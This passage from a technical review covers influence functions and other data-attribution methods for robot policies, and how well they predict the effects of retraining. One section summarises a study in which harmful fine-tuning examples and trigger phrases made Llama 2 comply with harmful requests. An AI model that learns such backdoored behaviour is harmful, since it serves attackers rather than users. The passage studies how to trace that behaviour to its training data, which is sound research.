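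Developers can also reduce the computing resources needed by using fewer parameters. Lee and colleagues did this by taking gradients from only selected layers of GR00T N1. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cleaner way. It freezes the original weights and trains two narrow matrices alongside each layer. At rank 16, the layer in the example would have about 66,000 trainable weights instead of 4.2 million. Fine-tuning cannot change the frozen weights, so leaving out their gradients loses nothing. Agia and colleagues fine-tuned π0 with LoRA, though they scored the demonstrations with a different policy.

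### An approximate inverse

ATHENA's other shortcut replaces the Gauss-Newton matrix with a low-rank approximation. A randomised algorithm finds the *r* directions in which the shortened gradients vary most, and the method discards the rest. If *V* contains those directions and the diagonal matrix Σ² contains the curvature along them, the core of the score is

$$(V^{\top}\varphi_f)^{\top}\,(\Sigma^2+\lambda I)^{-1}\,(V^{\top}\varphi_\xi).$$

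The discarded directions have the least curvature, so the exact inverse would give them the most weight. In the earlier example with a lifting direction and a gripping direction, the full calculation gave 1 − 4 = −3. Keeping only the lifting direction, which has far more curvature, gives +1, so the approximation reverses the sign and hides the disagreement about the grip. Discarding weak directions can also remove noise, so the approximation might improve some scores. Without comparing the scores, nobody can tell which effect is larger.

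For diagnosis, the exact inverse seems worth the computing time. Using only the first shortcut would take 73.2 GPU-hours for all 50 tasks, which is still 110 times faster than the original calculation.

### Balancing one task against the others

When one policy learns many tasks, a demonstration of stacking bowls can also affect how the robot wipes a board. ATHENA therefore uses CUPID's method to calculate two influences for each demonstration. The local influence uses rollouts of the demonstration's own task, and the cross-task influence uses rollouts of all the other tasks.

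Raw influences are hard to compare between tasks with different lengths and motions. The researchers had 120 demonstrations of each of six tasks for a two-armed robot. When they tried keeping the 480 with the highest overall influence, they were left with 115 demonstrations of picking fruit but only 13 of stacking bowls.

ATHENA avoids this by converting each influence to a rank and each rank to a utility *u*, which runs from nearly 1 for the best demonstration to nearly 0 for the worst. The final score is the product

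$$f = u_{\text{local}} \times u_{\text{cross}}.$$

A demonstration with utilities of 0.7 and 0.7 scores 0.49, the product of the two, while one with 0.95 and 0.4 scores 0.38. The local ranking compares demonstrations only with others of the same task, so every task has some demonstrations with high local utility. Selecting by this score gave a balanced mix of the six tasks.

The product helps choose a training set, but it does not estimate the effect of removing a demonstration. Ranks discard the size and sign of the influence, so half of a task's demonstrations get a local utility below 0.5 even if all of them help. An investigator would do better to use the underlying influences, which ATHENA calculates separately for every demonstration and rollout. The influences for a failed run could even point to a demonstration of another task.

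### Results in simulation

The main test used RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of tasks for two-armed robots. The researchers fine-tuned one π0 policy on all 50 tasks, scored the demonstrations, and fine-tuned again on what remained after removing the lowest-scoring ones. They tested each policy in clean scenes like those in the demonstrations and in harder, randomised ones. *ATHENA* labels its results by the share of demonstrations removed, so its ratio of 0.1 means that 90 per cent remained:

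| Share removed | Success in clean scenes | Success in randomised scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.42% | 15.44% |
| 10% | 44.70% | 17.72% |
| 25% | 42.00% | 14.84% |
| 50% | 43.36% | 17.30% |
| 75% | 35.38% | 12.40% |
| 90% | 23.94% | 9.70% |

Training on half the demonstrations apparently matched training on the full set. The evidence that curation improved the policy is weaker. Most of the success rates for individual tasks are whole percentages, which suggests 100 rollouts per task. On that assumption, the gain from removing 10 per cent of the demonstrations is about 1.5 standard errors in clean scenes and 3.5 in randomised ones. But these standard errors cover only chance variation between rollouts, and *ATHENA* does not report the number of training seeds or how much results varied between training runs.

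The rates for individual tasks suggest that this spread is large. In clean scenes, the policy trained on all the data put cans in a plastic box 55 per cent of the time. Removing 10, 25 and 50 per cent of the data gave success rates of 51, 16 and 77 per cent. The value of the removed demonstrations seems unlikely to explain that pattern. Removing demonstrations at random also sometimes improved the average over the 50 tasks, although ATHENA's selections did better overall.

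In *ATHENA*'s test on three tasks, curation raised success with a large pool of demonstrations but lowered it with a small one. The small pool had 150 clean demonstrations, while the large one had 1,650 and also included randomised scenes. Removing half of the large pool raised success from 36.3 to 48.3 per cent in clean scenes and from 37.0 to 42.3 per cent in randomised ones. Removing half of the small pool cut success from 23.0 to 10.0 per cent in clean scenes and from 11.7 to 4.7 per cent in randomised ones.

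### Results on six real tasks

For the real robot, the researchers recorded 720 demonstrations, lasting 6.9 hours. They compared a jointly trained policy with policies trained on two thirds of the data, running each policy 25 times on each task. *ATHENA* gives these success rates:

| Task | All data | Random two thirds | Shortest two thirds | ATHENA's two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick fruit | 76% | 68% | 64% | 84% |
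| Wipe a board | 72% | 52% | 56% | 68% |
| Stack bowls | 76% | 72% | 60% | 84% |
| Return a box | 68% | 64% | 60% | 80% |
| Stamp a seal | 40% | 32% | 36% | 64% |
| Retrieve from a shelf | 28% | 12% | 8% | 28% |
| Average | 60.0% | 50.0% | 47.3% | 68.0% |

The policy trained on the data ATHENA selected succeeded in 102 of 150 rollouts, compared with 90 for the policy trained on all the data. That difference is about 1.5 standard errors, and half of it comes from the seal-stamping task. ATHENA's policy had 27 more successes than the one trained on randomly selected data. That gap is too large to attribute to chance in the rollouts, though chance in training could still explain part of it.

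In *ATHENA*, keeping the shortest recordings did no better than choosing at random, whereas in *CuraEval* it did about as well as CUPID. One possible reason is that *ATHENA*'s six tasks take different amounts of time. If the researchers ranked all 720 recordings together, they would have deleted mostly recordings of the longest tasks, but *ATHENA* does not specify how they ranked them.

The box task, which resembles CUPID's Bookshelf experiment, is the closest this work comes to a diagnosis. In the largest group of demonstrations, the operator drags the box across a dark tablecloth that also holds distracting objects. In a smaller group, the operator lifts the box over an obstacle on a light tablecloth. The smallest group includes both the distracting objects and the obstacle, which again requires lifting. A policy trained on this task alone sometimes dragged the box into the obstacle instead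 of lifting it over. Curation increased the smallest group's share of the data, and success rose from 52 to 74 per cent. This suggests that influence scores can help correct a misleading association in a billion-parameter policy, but the researchers report no random-removal control for this experiment.

### Data curated with one policy and used for another

Demonstrations selected using one policy can improve another. CUPID used small diffusion policies to select demonstrations for the rope and bin tasks. These also greatly improved π0, even though Agia and colleagues deliberately worded its bin-task instruction to suggest neither sliding nor lifting. Pretraining on many other tasks had not made π0 robust to clumsy demonstrations or an unreliable strategy.

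*ATHENA* fine-tuned the later π0.5 on demonstrations selected with π0. Removing 10 per cent of the demonstrations raised average success from 57.00 to 67.30 per cent in clean scenes and from 25.68 to 37.77 per cent in randomised ones. With half removed, the rates were 63.28 and 34.23 per cent.

These gains are much larger than those for π0, which is surprising because the scores were calculated on π0. Part of the explanation may be a poor baseline. Four tasks account for more than 60 per cent of the gain in clean scenes from removing a tenth of the data. In one of them, the π0.5 policy trained on all the data rang a bell in 85 per cent of the randomised scenes but only 6 per cent of the clean ones. Randomised scenes are harder, so the policy may have had some problem unrelated to the choice of demonstrations. The other 46 tasks gained about 4 percentage points on average in clean scenes.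 In randomised scenes, the gain was spread over more tasks. There was no random-removal control for π0.5 either.

Agia and colleagues argue that their selections transfer to other policies because clumsy motions and unreliable strategies are properties of the data. Any policy able to fit the demonstrations will learn these flaws, so removing them should help almost any policy. If this is right, developers could score demonstrations with a small policy and use the scores to choose training data for a large one.

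The same argument limits what the scores can explain. The more a score reflects lasting properties of the data, the less it depends on the policy that failed. Suppose π0 drops the metal part in 30 of 100 runs, and a small diffusion policy trained on the same 150 demonstrations drops it in 5. Scores from the small policy might identify clumsy demonstrations that harm both policies, but they would not explain the extra 25 drops. If π0 drops the part because it misreads the written instruction, a small policy that receives no instructions cannot fail for that reason.

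In TuckBox, however, a transferable score was a good guide to the cause, because sliding would have failed in any policy that had learned it from the demonstrations. Transferred scores can therefore still help with diagnosis, but an investigator needs evidence that the failing policy learned the same harmful behaviour as the policy used to compute the scores.

Neither transfer result shows that the scores of individual demonstrations agree between policies. Deleting a set of demonstrations can help both policies even if different demonstrations in the set harmed each one. Agia and colleagues also stress that the same demonstration can influence models differently. In their tests, π0 did better than the diffusion policies on the original data but about the same or slightly worse on the curated data, which they had tailored to the diffusion policies. A more direct test, which ATHENA's shortcuts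 make computationally feasible, would score the same demonstrations with both π0 and π0.5 and compare the rankings.

### Pretraining data

All of these results concern fine-tuning data, a tiny part of what such a model learns from. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, puts π0's robot pretraining data at about 10,000 hours, more than a thousand times as much as the simulated demonstrations that ATHENA scored. Some later models use 20,000 hours or more. Pretraining data matters for failures because π0 learns robustness and recovery from its variety, then precision from curated demonstrations, as *Physical AI* (2026) describes. None of the 150 successful demonstrations shows a part slipping. If the arm reacts badly when a part starts to tilt, it may have learned that reaction in pretraining, but scoring the 150 demonstrations would still rank one of them last.

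For a large company, the main obstacle is probably the mathematics rather than the computation. At ATHENA's rate, scoring 10,000 hours of recordings would take about 27,500 GPU-hours, or a little over a day on 1,000 GPUs. But the influence function applies to training examples in the loss that the finished policy minimises, and pretraining recordings aren't in that loss. They affect only the point from which fine-tuning starts.

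For example, suppose pretraining leaves the constant policy at *c*₀, and developers then fine-tune it on the actions 0, 0, 0 and 4 for two steps with a learning rate of ½. The result is

$$c = 1 + \tfrac14(c_0-1).$$

A pretraining recording that raised *c*₀ by 1 would raise the final output by ¼, and longer fine-tuning would reduce that effect further. In a large network, the effect may shrink in situations that the fine-tuning demonstrations cover but remain nearly unchanged in those they don't, such as the tilting part. Metagradients could in principle trace the effect through both pretraining and fine-tuning, though DataMIL's cover only the end of training.

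The two stages can also differ in form. As *Physical AI* explains, π0.5 learns to output discrete action tokens in pretraining, and its developers add the flow-matching component afterwards. A pretraining recording therefore has no gradient for that component's parameters. GR00T N1 learns partly from videos that contain no recorded actions, so software infers them. If the robot learns a bad grip from such a video, the fault may lie in the inferred action rather than the video.

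*ATHENA* leaves pretraining to future work and warns that influence estimates from fine-tuning may not carry over to it. The closest work is DataMIL, which scored Open X-Embodiment, the dataset that supplied 970,000 pretraining episodes for a VLA called OpenVLA. But DataMIL estimated which recordings would help a new policy learn a task, not which ones had shaped an existing policy. No one appears to have traced a robot's actions to the web images and text used to train its vision-language backbone. Size alone does not rule this out, since Grosse and colleagues have applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

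Researchers have added or removed whole sources of pretraining data and trained again. *Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that in such tests of π0.5, data from other robots and environments was important for success in unfamiliar homes. Web data helped mainly with objects missing from the robot data, and its effect on overall success was not statistically significant. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) found that adding sources can make a policy worse. With the backbone frozen, pretraining on an initial collection gave 77.3 per cent success on LIBERO, 10.4 percentage points more than training from scratch. Adding real recordings from other types of robot lowered success to 73.8 per cent, and adding simulated recordings as well lowered it to 72.1 per cent.

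These comparisons measure the effect of retraining directly, so they avoid the approximations in an influence function. *From Association to Decision Value* (2026) also works with whole collections and addresses which of several should be used to train a policy. But comparing collections cannot identify which recordings are responsible, and testing another source takes another pretraining run. The order in which sources are added also matters. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* added its sources one after another, so the 1.7-point drop for simulated data applies only to a model whose training data already included the other two.

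## How accurate are the scores when checked against retraining?

Attribution scores can predict the results of retraining almost exactly when only about 1 per cent of the training data changes, but the method that does this must differentiate through a whole training run. Methods that need less compute are usually much less accurate. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers, language models and image generators. No one appears to have published a test comparing demonstrations' scores with the change in a robot's success rate after retraining without those demonstrations.

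Researchers check scores against retraining in two main ways. In leave-one-out validation, they delete one item, retrain, and compare the actual change with the predicted one. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well the scores rank the results of training on many random subsets of the data.

### Deleting one demonstration at a time

Leave-one-out validation is the more direct check, but on a robot its results would be mostly noise. Suppose the effects of the 150 demonstrations on the arm's success rate have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, while the success rates of policies trained with different seeds have a standard deviation of 10 points. Measuring each policy with only 20 rollouts adds an error of about the same size. Even perfectly accurate scores would then correlate at only 0.07 with the results of deleting each demonstration and retraining once.

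Averaging over more training runs would raise the correlation. Reaching 0.9 would require training about 800 policies for each deleted demonstration, for a total of 120,000 policies and 2.4 million rollouts. A low correlation in a smaller test could therefore come from inaccurate scores or from too few training runs.

### Ranking random subsets

LDS gives a clearer signal because each retraining run changes much more of the data. Park and colleagues introduced it with TRAK. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) describes the usual procedure. Researchers draw *M* random subsets of the same size, train *R* models on each with different seeds, and average their results for each subset. They predict each subset's result by adding up the scores of its items, then calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the averages. The check takes *MR*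 training runs.

Suppose 146 of the 150 demonstrations always stay in the training set, and each subset adds two of the other four. An attribution method gives these four scores of −8 for A, −3 for B, +2 for C and +6 for D. Training on every pair gives these results:

| Pair added | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Success rate | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −11 | 1 | 58% | 1 |
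| A and C | −6 | 2 | 66% | 3 |
| A and D | −2 | 3 | 62% | 2 |
| B and C | −1 | 4 | 74% | 5 |
| B and D | +3 | 5 | 71% | 4 |
| C and D | +8 | 6 | 80% | 6 |

If *d* is the difference between a subset's two ranks, the rank correlation is

$$\text{LDS} = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{M(M^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 4}{6\times 35} \approx 0.89.$$

An LDS of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means the scores do no better than chance. If the predictions and results follow bell curves, scores with an LDS of 0.2 would put two random subsets in the right order about 57 per cent of the time, rising to 64 per cent at an LDS of 0.4 and 86 per cent at 0.9.

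To check the scores for all 150 demonstrations, it would be enough to train on 100 random halves of the data with 20 seeds each. Accurate scores would then reach an LDS of about 0.9, assuming the same noise as before and that the demonstrations' effects are additive. This requires 2,000 policies and 40,000 rollouts, a sixtieth of what leave-one-out validation needs. At 30 seconds per rollout, it would take two weeks of arm time.

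### What a high LDS can hide

A high LDS does not show that demonstration 37's score is right. If that score had the wrong sign and the other 149 were exact, the LDS on random halves would typically still be about 0.99, because one score has little effect on a sum of 75 scores. An investigator who suspects a particular demonstration would still have to retrain without it to check.

LDS also can't detect an error that all the scores share. If we subtract 10 from each score in the example, all four become negative, which would mean that every demonstration did harm. But every sum falls by 20, so the ranking and the LDS stay the same. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change them either. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out that some approximations of the Hessian produce scores that correlate well with retraining but are wrong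 in size by a large factor.

The most common criticism of LDS is that it assumes effects add up. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, adapted here to demonstrations. Suppose A and B each teach the arm to grasp, C and D each teach it to place, and the arm succeeds only if it has learned both. Training on A and B fails, as does training on C and D, but the other four pairs succeed. By symmetry, all four demonstrations get the same score, so every pair has the same sum and the scores cannot rank the pairs. No other individual scores would do better, because the outcome depends on the combination.

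A low LDS can therefore mean either that the scores are inaccurate or that no sum of individual scores could predict the results. Park and colleagues note that influence functions also implicitly assume that effects add up, because a first-order approximation sums the effects of changing each training example's weight separately.

### Did influence functions fail, or did the tests?

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021) reported that influence functions often predict the results of leave-one-out retraining poorly in deep networks. Bae and colleagues replied in 2022 that the usual formula approximates a small adjustment to a finished network, not retraining, so its scores could be accurate about that adjustment and still fail this test.

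Mlodozeniec and colleagues later argued that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". They trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete, then retrained it with individual examples left out. They predicted the effect of leaving out each example using unrolled differentiation, which, like DataMIL's metagradients, tracks how an example's weight affects the model through the steps of training. The correlation between these predictions and individual retraining runs was close to zero, but it approached 0.9 when they averaged the results over hundreds of random seeds.

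Averaging over seeds helps to separate the two explanations because it removes noise. If a score estimates the wrong quantity, the correlation will still level off well below 1, however many seeds the researchers use. The concrete experiment shows that noise can hide accurate predictions almost completely. It doesn't refute Bae and colleagues, because the network was tiny and unrolled differentiation avoids some of the assumptions they criticised in influence functions.

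Mlodozeniec and colleagues also proved that the result of unrolled differentiation converges to the influence function as training continues, apart from a component along directions in which the loss is flat. The proof assumes certain conditions, including a learning rate that shrinks over time, but does not require the loss to have a single minimum. In their test on the concrete data, the predictions of the two methods had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training.

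Their larger proposal, distributional attribution, is to predict how removing data changes the whole distribution of results over training runs, not only the average. In one small regression problem, removing a particular example barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs. On the concrete data, they ranked random subsets once by their effect on the average and once by their effect on the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings shared only 8 per cent of their members, about what chance would give.

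This difference could matter a great deal for a robot. The success rates of Bedi's policies ranged from 0 to 100 per cent when only the seed changed. A group of demonstrations that makes results this variable might have little effect on the average, even though it makes a failed policy much more likely. This is an inference from the tests on small networks, in which only unrolled differentiation predicted changes in variance well.

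### Rescaled and Bayesian influence functions

Rescaled influence functions address the underestimation of large effects. They apply the leverage correction by dividing each item's estimate by 1 − *h* before adding up the estimates for a group. This helps most with isolated demonstrations, such as the one from the far corner of the tray.

Rescaling helps less when many ordinary demonstrations are removed at once, because it corrects for each removal separately and misses their combined effect. If 50 of the constant policy's 150 demonstrations are removed, each has a leverage of only 1/150, so rescaling barely changes the estimate, which stays about a third too small.

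Bayesian influence functions avoid inverting the Hessian. They replace the single trained network with a distribution over parameter settings, in which settings with a lower training loss are more likely. If the probability of *θ* is proportional to exp(−*βL*(*θ*)), giving item *ξ* some extra weight *w* changes the average of a measure *f* at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[f]}{dw}\bigg|_{w=0} = -\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(\theta),\,\ell(\xi;\theta)\big).$$

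If settings that fit the item well also tend to score well on *f*, the covariance is negative and the influence is positive. For the constant policy trained on the actions 0, 0, 0 and 4, *c* has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.1 when *β* = 10. Its covariance with the loss on the action 4 is −0.3, so the influence is 3, which matches the ordinary formula.

Software samples many parameter settings near the trained ones and calculates the covariance from their losses. This doesn't require a matrix with an entry for every pair of parameters, which is an advantage for large models. The estimate depends on how many settings the software samples and how far those settings are from the trained ones, and a small covariance is hard to measure from a few samples.

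### Following the actual training run

The most accurate predictions so far come from *MAGIC* (2025), which calculates exactly how the result of training changes with each item's weight. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1 per cent of the data, the method's LDS was close to 1, while competing methods often had an LDS below 0.4. In the examples they plotted, it also predicted the size of the new loss almost exactly.

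Accuracy fell when 20 per cent of the data was removed, because even an exact derivative gives only a linear approximation. An investigator testing the effect of one or two of the 150 demonstrations would remove only about 1 per cent of the data, and such derivatives work best for changes that small. But the same accuracy can't be assumed for DataMIL, because it follows only the end of training and averages scores over several training sets.

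Scores computed by following the training run can also be inaccurate if they assume the wrong optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of scores with the results of removing an item from one training step and replaying the rest of the run. One set assumed plain gradient descent, as most such methods do. The other accounted for AdamW, the optimiser used in training, which adjusts the step size for each parameter according to its past gradients and uses momentum, which carries the effect of one step into later ones.

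| Model and training data | Learning rate | Scores assuming plain gradient descent | Scores accounting for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image network, handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
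| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The numbers are rank correlations between predicted and actual effects. Using the right optimiser and lowering the learning rate each helped in every case. A larger step makes the first-order approximation less accurate, and the errors accumulate over the steps that follow. The scores therefore tend to be least accurate for items from early in training, when many steps remain.

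The researchers avoided most of the noise from random seeds by replaying the same run. This also makes their test more relevant to someone investigating one failed policy than an average over new seeds would be. But the test removes an item from only one training step, while deleting a demonstration removes it from every step that used it.

### Tests on language models

The strongest negative evidence comes from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, published at a major language-processing conference in 2025. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters, using LoRA, and tested two approximations of the influence function, LiSSA and DataInf, and a simpler gradient comparison without the Hessian. For comparison, they ranked training examples by how similarly the model represented them internally.

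Each test had an expected answer. If the model gave a harmful reply, the most influential training example should be one of the harmful ones. In other tests it should come from the same category as the test question, or contain the same trigger phrase that made the model misbehave. The table gives the percentage of cases in which Llama 2's top-ranked example was of the expected kind:

| Test | No Hessian | LiSSA | DataInf | Similar representations |
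|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 50% of the data | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful examples, 25% of the data | 29.2 | 40.8 | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotions, five categories | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Grammar, ten categories | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic, ten categories | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| One trigger phrase | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
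| Five trigger phrases | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

The harmful examples clearly caused the harmful replies. Llama 2 complied with 90.48 per cent of harmful requests after fine-tuning on the mixture, but with only 0.48 per cent after fine-tuning on the benign examples alone. Yet when harmful examples made up 8 per cent of the data, two of the methods almost never ranked a harmful example first, whereas random choice would have done so 8 per cent of the time. A few benign examples with unusually large gradients could explain this if they ranked near the top for almost every reply.

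The category tests are weaker evidence because an example from another category can also affect the answer. They also favour similarity-based methods, since examples from the same category tend to look alike. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by fine-tuning new models on the examples each method selected. Selecting by similarity produced better models than selecting by influence on the emotion and grammar tasks, while all the methods did about equally well on arithmetic.

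They offer three explanations for the failures. The first is that damping overwhelms the Hessian. They argue that in a large model the Hessian has few curved directions relative to the number of parameters, so that

$$(H+\lambda I)^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{\lambda} I.$$

The influence function approximately reduces to a comparison of gradients only if the damping *λ* is large compared with the curvature. Having few curved directions is not enough, because the training gradients may lie mainly in those directions. With *λ* = 0.1, the inverse of the damped Hessian is 10 in a flat direction and about 0.01 in a direction with a curvature of 100. Still, LiSSA and the method without a Hessian gave nearly the same results in most tests, so the curvature evidently made little difference to LiSSA's scores.

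Their second explanation is that fine-tuning may not have converged. The accuracy of the gradient-based scores fluctuated between checkpoints, while similarity stayed accurate. Choosing a different checkpoint could therefore change which training example an investigator blames.

The third explanation, which they consider the most fundamental, is that changes in parameters need not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on benign examples and fine-tuning on harmful ones moved the parameters by about the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful examples changed the model's safety. This objection is weaker than it seems, because an influence function also uses the gradient of the measure and so can predict very different effects for two changes of the same length. The result does show that the size of a parameter change is a poor guide to its importance.

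### A retraining test on image generators

Diffusion policies have more in common with image generators, where influence functions have done better. In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) reject LDS as unreliable and test attribution by trying to stop a model from generating the same image again. They attribute 20 generated images at a time, delete the 2 per cent of training data that scores highest for each, retrain from scratch, and generate the images again from the same starting noise.

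This works because image generators produce consistent images across retraining runs. Even after the researchers deleted 40 per cent of the data at random and retrained, the same noise produced almost the same images. If deleting the highest-scoring items changes an image much more than random deletion does, those items probably influenced it. The researchers express this comparison as an AUC, where 0.5 means that deleting those items had no more effect than random deletion and 1 means that it always had more.

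| Method | CIFAR10 | ArtBench10 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar images (CLIP) | 0.660 | 0.654 | 0.716 |
| D-TRAK | 0.702 | 0.748 | 0.713 |
| MUCS | 0.897 | 0.843 | 0.757 |

CUPID takes its function *q* from D-TRAK, a method by Zheng and colleagues. D-TRAK did better than image similarity on two datasets and about equally well on the third, so this test gives some support for *q* in the kind of model it was designed for.

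MUCS, the researchers' own method, reverses the direction of most attribution methods by making a copy of the model forget the generated image, then looking for training images on which the copy has become worse. MUCS was the most accurate method on all three datasets, averaged over four measures of image similarity. Nobody appears to have tried the equivalent for a robot, which would involve making a policy forget the actions that led to a drop and checking which demonstrations it then reproduces less accurately.

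### What should carry over to robot policies

These studies did not test robot policies, so their implications for robots are inferences. Unfinished training is probably the most general problem. If fine-tuning stops before the loss reaches a minimum, an influence function calculated at the end could miss much of what happened earlier in training. The Llama 3.2 results suggest that scores calculated over the course of training would be more accurate, particularly if they account for the optimiser and the learning rate is low.

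The evidence on using only some layers is mixed. In the MUCS experiments on COCO, changing only one type of layer gave an AUC of 0.757, and changing whole Transformer blocks gave about 0.73, a difference that could be due to chance. Leaving out layers can therefore be harmless, but the best layers for image generation may not be the best for a robot. For example, if the selected layers don't control the grip, their gradients could miss the demonstration that taught the robot how to grip. LoRA avoids this problem, but it did not make the scores reliable in the language-model tests.

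Random noise in the loss should be a problem for diffusion and flow-matching robot policies too, since they use the same kind of loss as image diffusion models. MUCS compares each training image's loss before and after forgetting, using the same noise both times and for every image. When Serrà and colleagues used different noise draws, the average AUC on COCO fell from 0.757 to 0.61, which removed more than half of the method's advantage over chance. Researchers comparing losses across robot demonstrations should use the same noise for all of them, as PICKER does.

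Robot policies probably won't be as consistent across retraining as image generators are. A retrained policy can start from the same noise as the original, but a tiny difference in its first action can compound into a different outcome. Investigators would have to compare failure rates over many rollouts instead of comparing a single run before and after retraining.

### Why success is harder to predict than loss

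Even a high LDS for a policy's loss would not show that the scores predict success. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) tested policies that move chess pieces, with 1,000 simulated trials of each. The policy with the lowest validation loss never succeeded. The error in a policy's actions was not a much better guide to success. After about 79,000 training updates, policies trained on five different amounts of data all had errors of 22 to 24 millimetres, but their success rates ranged from 8 to 48 per cent.

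The published test that comes closest to measuring a robot's success is from reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from its own attempts instead of from demonstrations. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how one recorded moment of experience affects the policy after further rounds of training. Removing that moment changes the next policy update directly. The updated policy then behaves differently, so it also collects different experience. In imitation learning from a fixed set of demonstrations, only the first effect occurs.

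The researchers measured LDS on two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah. For each robot, they removed 100 random subsets of 4,096 recorded moments and retrained 32 times without each subset, collecting new experience every time. They repeated the whole test with three seeds.

| Scores | LDS on Ant | LDS on HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 |
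| RL-IF, direct effect only | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| RL-IF, both effects | 0.19 | 0.22 |

An LDS of about 0.2 is clearly better than chance but leaves most of the variation between subsets unexplained. The LDS was also measured against the change in validation loss, not the reward the robot earned. To connect the two, Liu and colleagues use a target that weights the log-probability of each action by how much better it turned out than expected, much as CUPID weights actions by success or failure. They prove that for small changes in the policy, the change in an ideal version of this target matches the change in expected reward. The proof does not cover larger changes or errors in estimating how good each action was.

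Liu and colleagues explain that leave-one-out validation is difficult here because removing one recorded moment usually has a negligible effect on the final policy. Results also vary widely between retraining runs, since chance events lead the policy to collect different experience. They tried this validation on FrozenLake, a small grid game that is much simpler than controlling a robot arm, using 256 retraining runs to estimate the effects of individual deletions. The full version of RL-IF had a correlation of 0.69 with those effects, compared with 0.54 for TracIn.

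CUPID's scores probably can't correlate strongly with the results of the same kind of test. In *CuraEval*, rankings from different scoring policies typically correlated with each other at about 0.24. If each ranking combines a shared signal with independent noise, a single ranking can correlate with the true effects averaged over training seeds at no more than √0.24, or about 0.49. Errors that all the rankings share would lower this limit further.

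Scores this inaccurate can still be useful for choosing data. Liu and colleagues used the direct-effect version of RL-IF to discard the most harmful experience in six simulated environments, including the Ant and HalfCheetah robots. Their policies needed 42.8 per cent fewer rollouts on average to match ordinary training, even though the scores had an LDS of only about 0.2 on those two robots.

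## When is no single demonstration to blame?

A robot can fail even when no single demonstration is responsible. The training set may lack a demonstration that would have prevented the failure, or several demonstrations may have taught the same mistake. Small errors may have built up during the run, or the gripper may be worn. In each of these cases, a ranking of the 150 demonstrations would still put one last, and its influence score would usually be negative.

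### Why some scores are always negative

The constant policy trained on the actions 0, 0, 0 and 4 had scores of +1, +1, +1 and −3. These add up to zero, as exact influence scores do whenever training reaches the minimum of the average loss. Each score multiplies the same two factors by the gradient of one demonstration's loss, and at the minimum those gradients cancel:

$$\sum_i \Psi(\xi_i) = -\nabla J^{\top} H^{-1}\sum_i \nabla \ell(\xi_i;\hat\theta) = 0.$$

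So unless every score is zero, at least one must be negative, however good the recordings are.

The signs of the scores also depend on what counts as success. When any action below 1 succeeded, the exact scores were −2.4 for the 4 and +0.8 for each 0. If actions above 1 succeeded instead, the same recordings would score +2.4 and −0.8, so three of the four demonstrations would have negative scores.

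*An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020), a statistics paper on how much a conclusion can depend on a few data points, shows that the scores sum to zero for a broad class of estimators. It also shows that about half the scores should be negative in a simple regression whose data fit the model's assumptions perfectly. Even a successful deletion test, in which removing the lowest-ranked demonstrations improves the policy, shows that they mattered but doesn't prove that anything was wrong with them. Similarly, a study of 23,741 people in Oregon found that health insurance improved several measures of health, but removing less than 1 per cent of the sample could reverse most of the findings.

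The total stays at zero under damping and random projection, because they multiply every gradient by the same matrix, but not under regularisation. If we add a penalty of *c*²/8 to the constant policy's loss, training gives *c* = 0.8, and the same two rollouts give scores of +0.64 for each 0 and −2.56 for the 4, for a total of −0.64. The gradients also may not cancel if training stops early, or if the scores come from a pretrained checkpoint, as they do in *ZOIF* (2026), a method for selecting language-model data. CUPID's practical scores may not add up to zero either, because they use *q* instead of the training loss.

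*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) introduced TracIn, whose idealised scores add up to the total reduction in the measured loss during training. The scores could therefore all be positive, but one demonstration would still rank last. RoboDrop's automatic rule is unusual in allowing for cases where no demonstration should be removed.

### A demonstration that nobody recorded

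None of the 150 recordings shows a part starting to tilt. When a part tilts, the arm's response depends on what the policy learned in other situations. The recordings that shaped this response may get low scores, but deleting them would not teach the arm how to recover.

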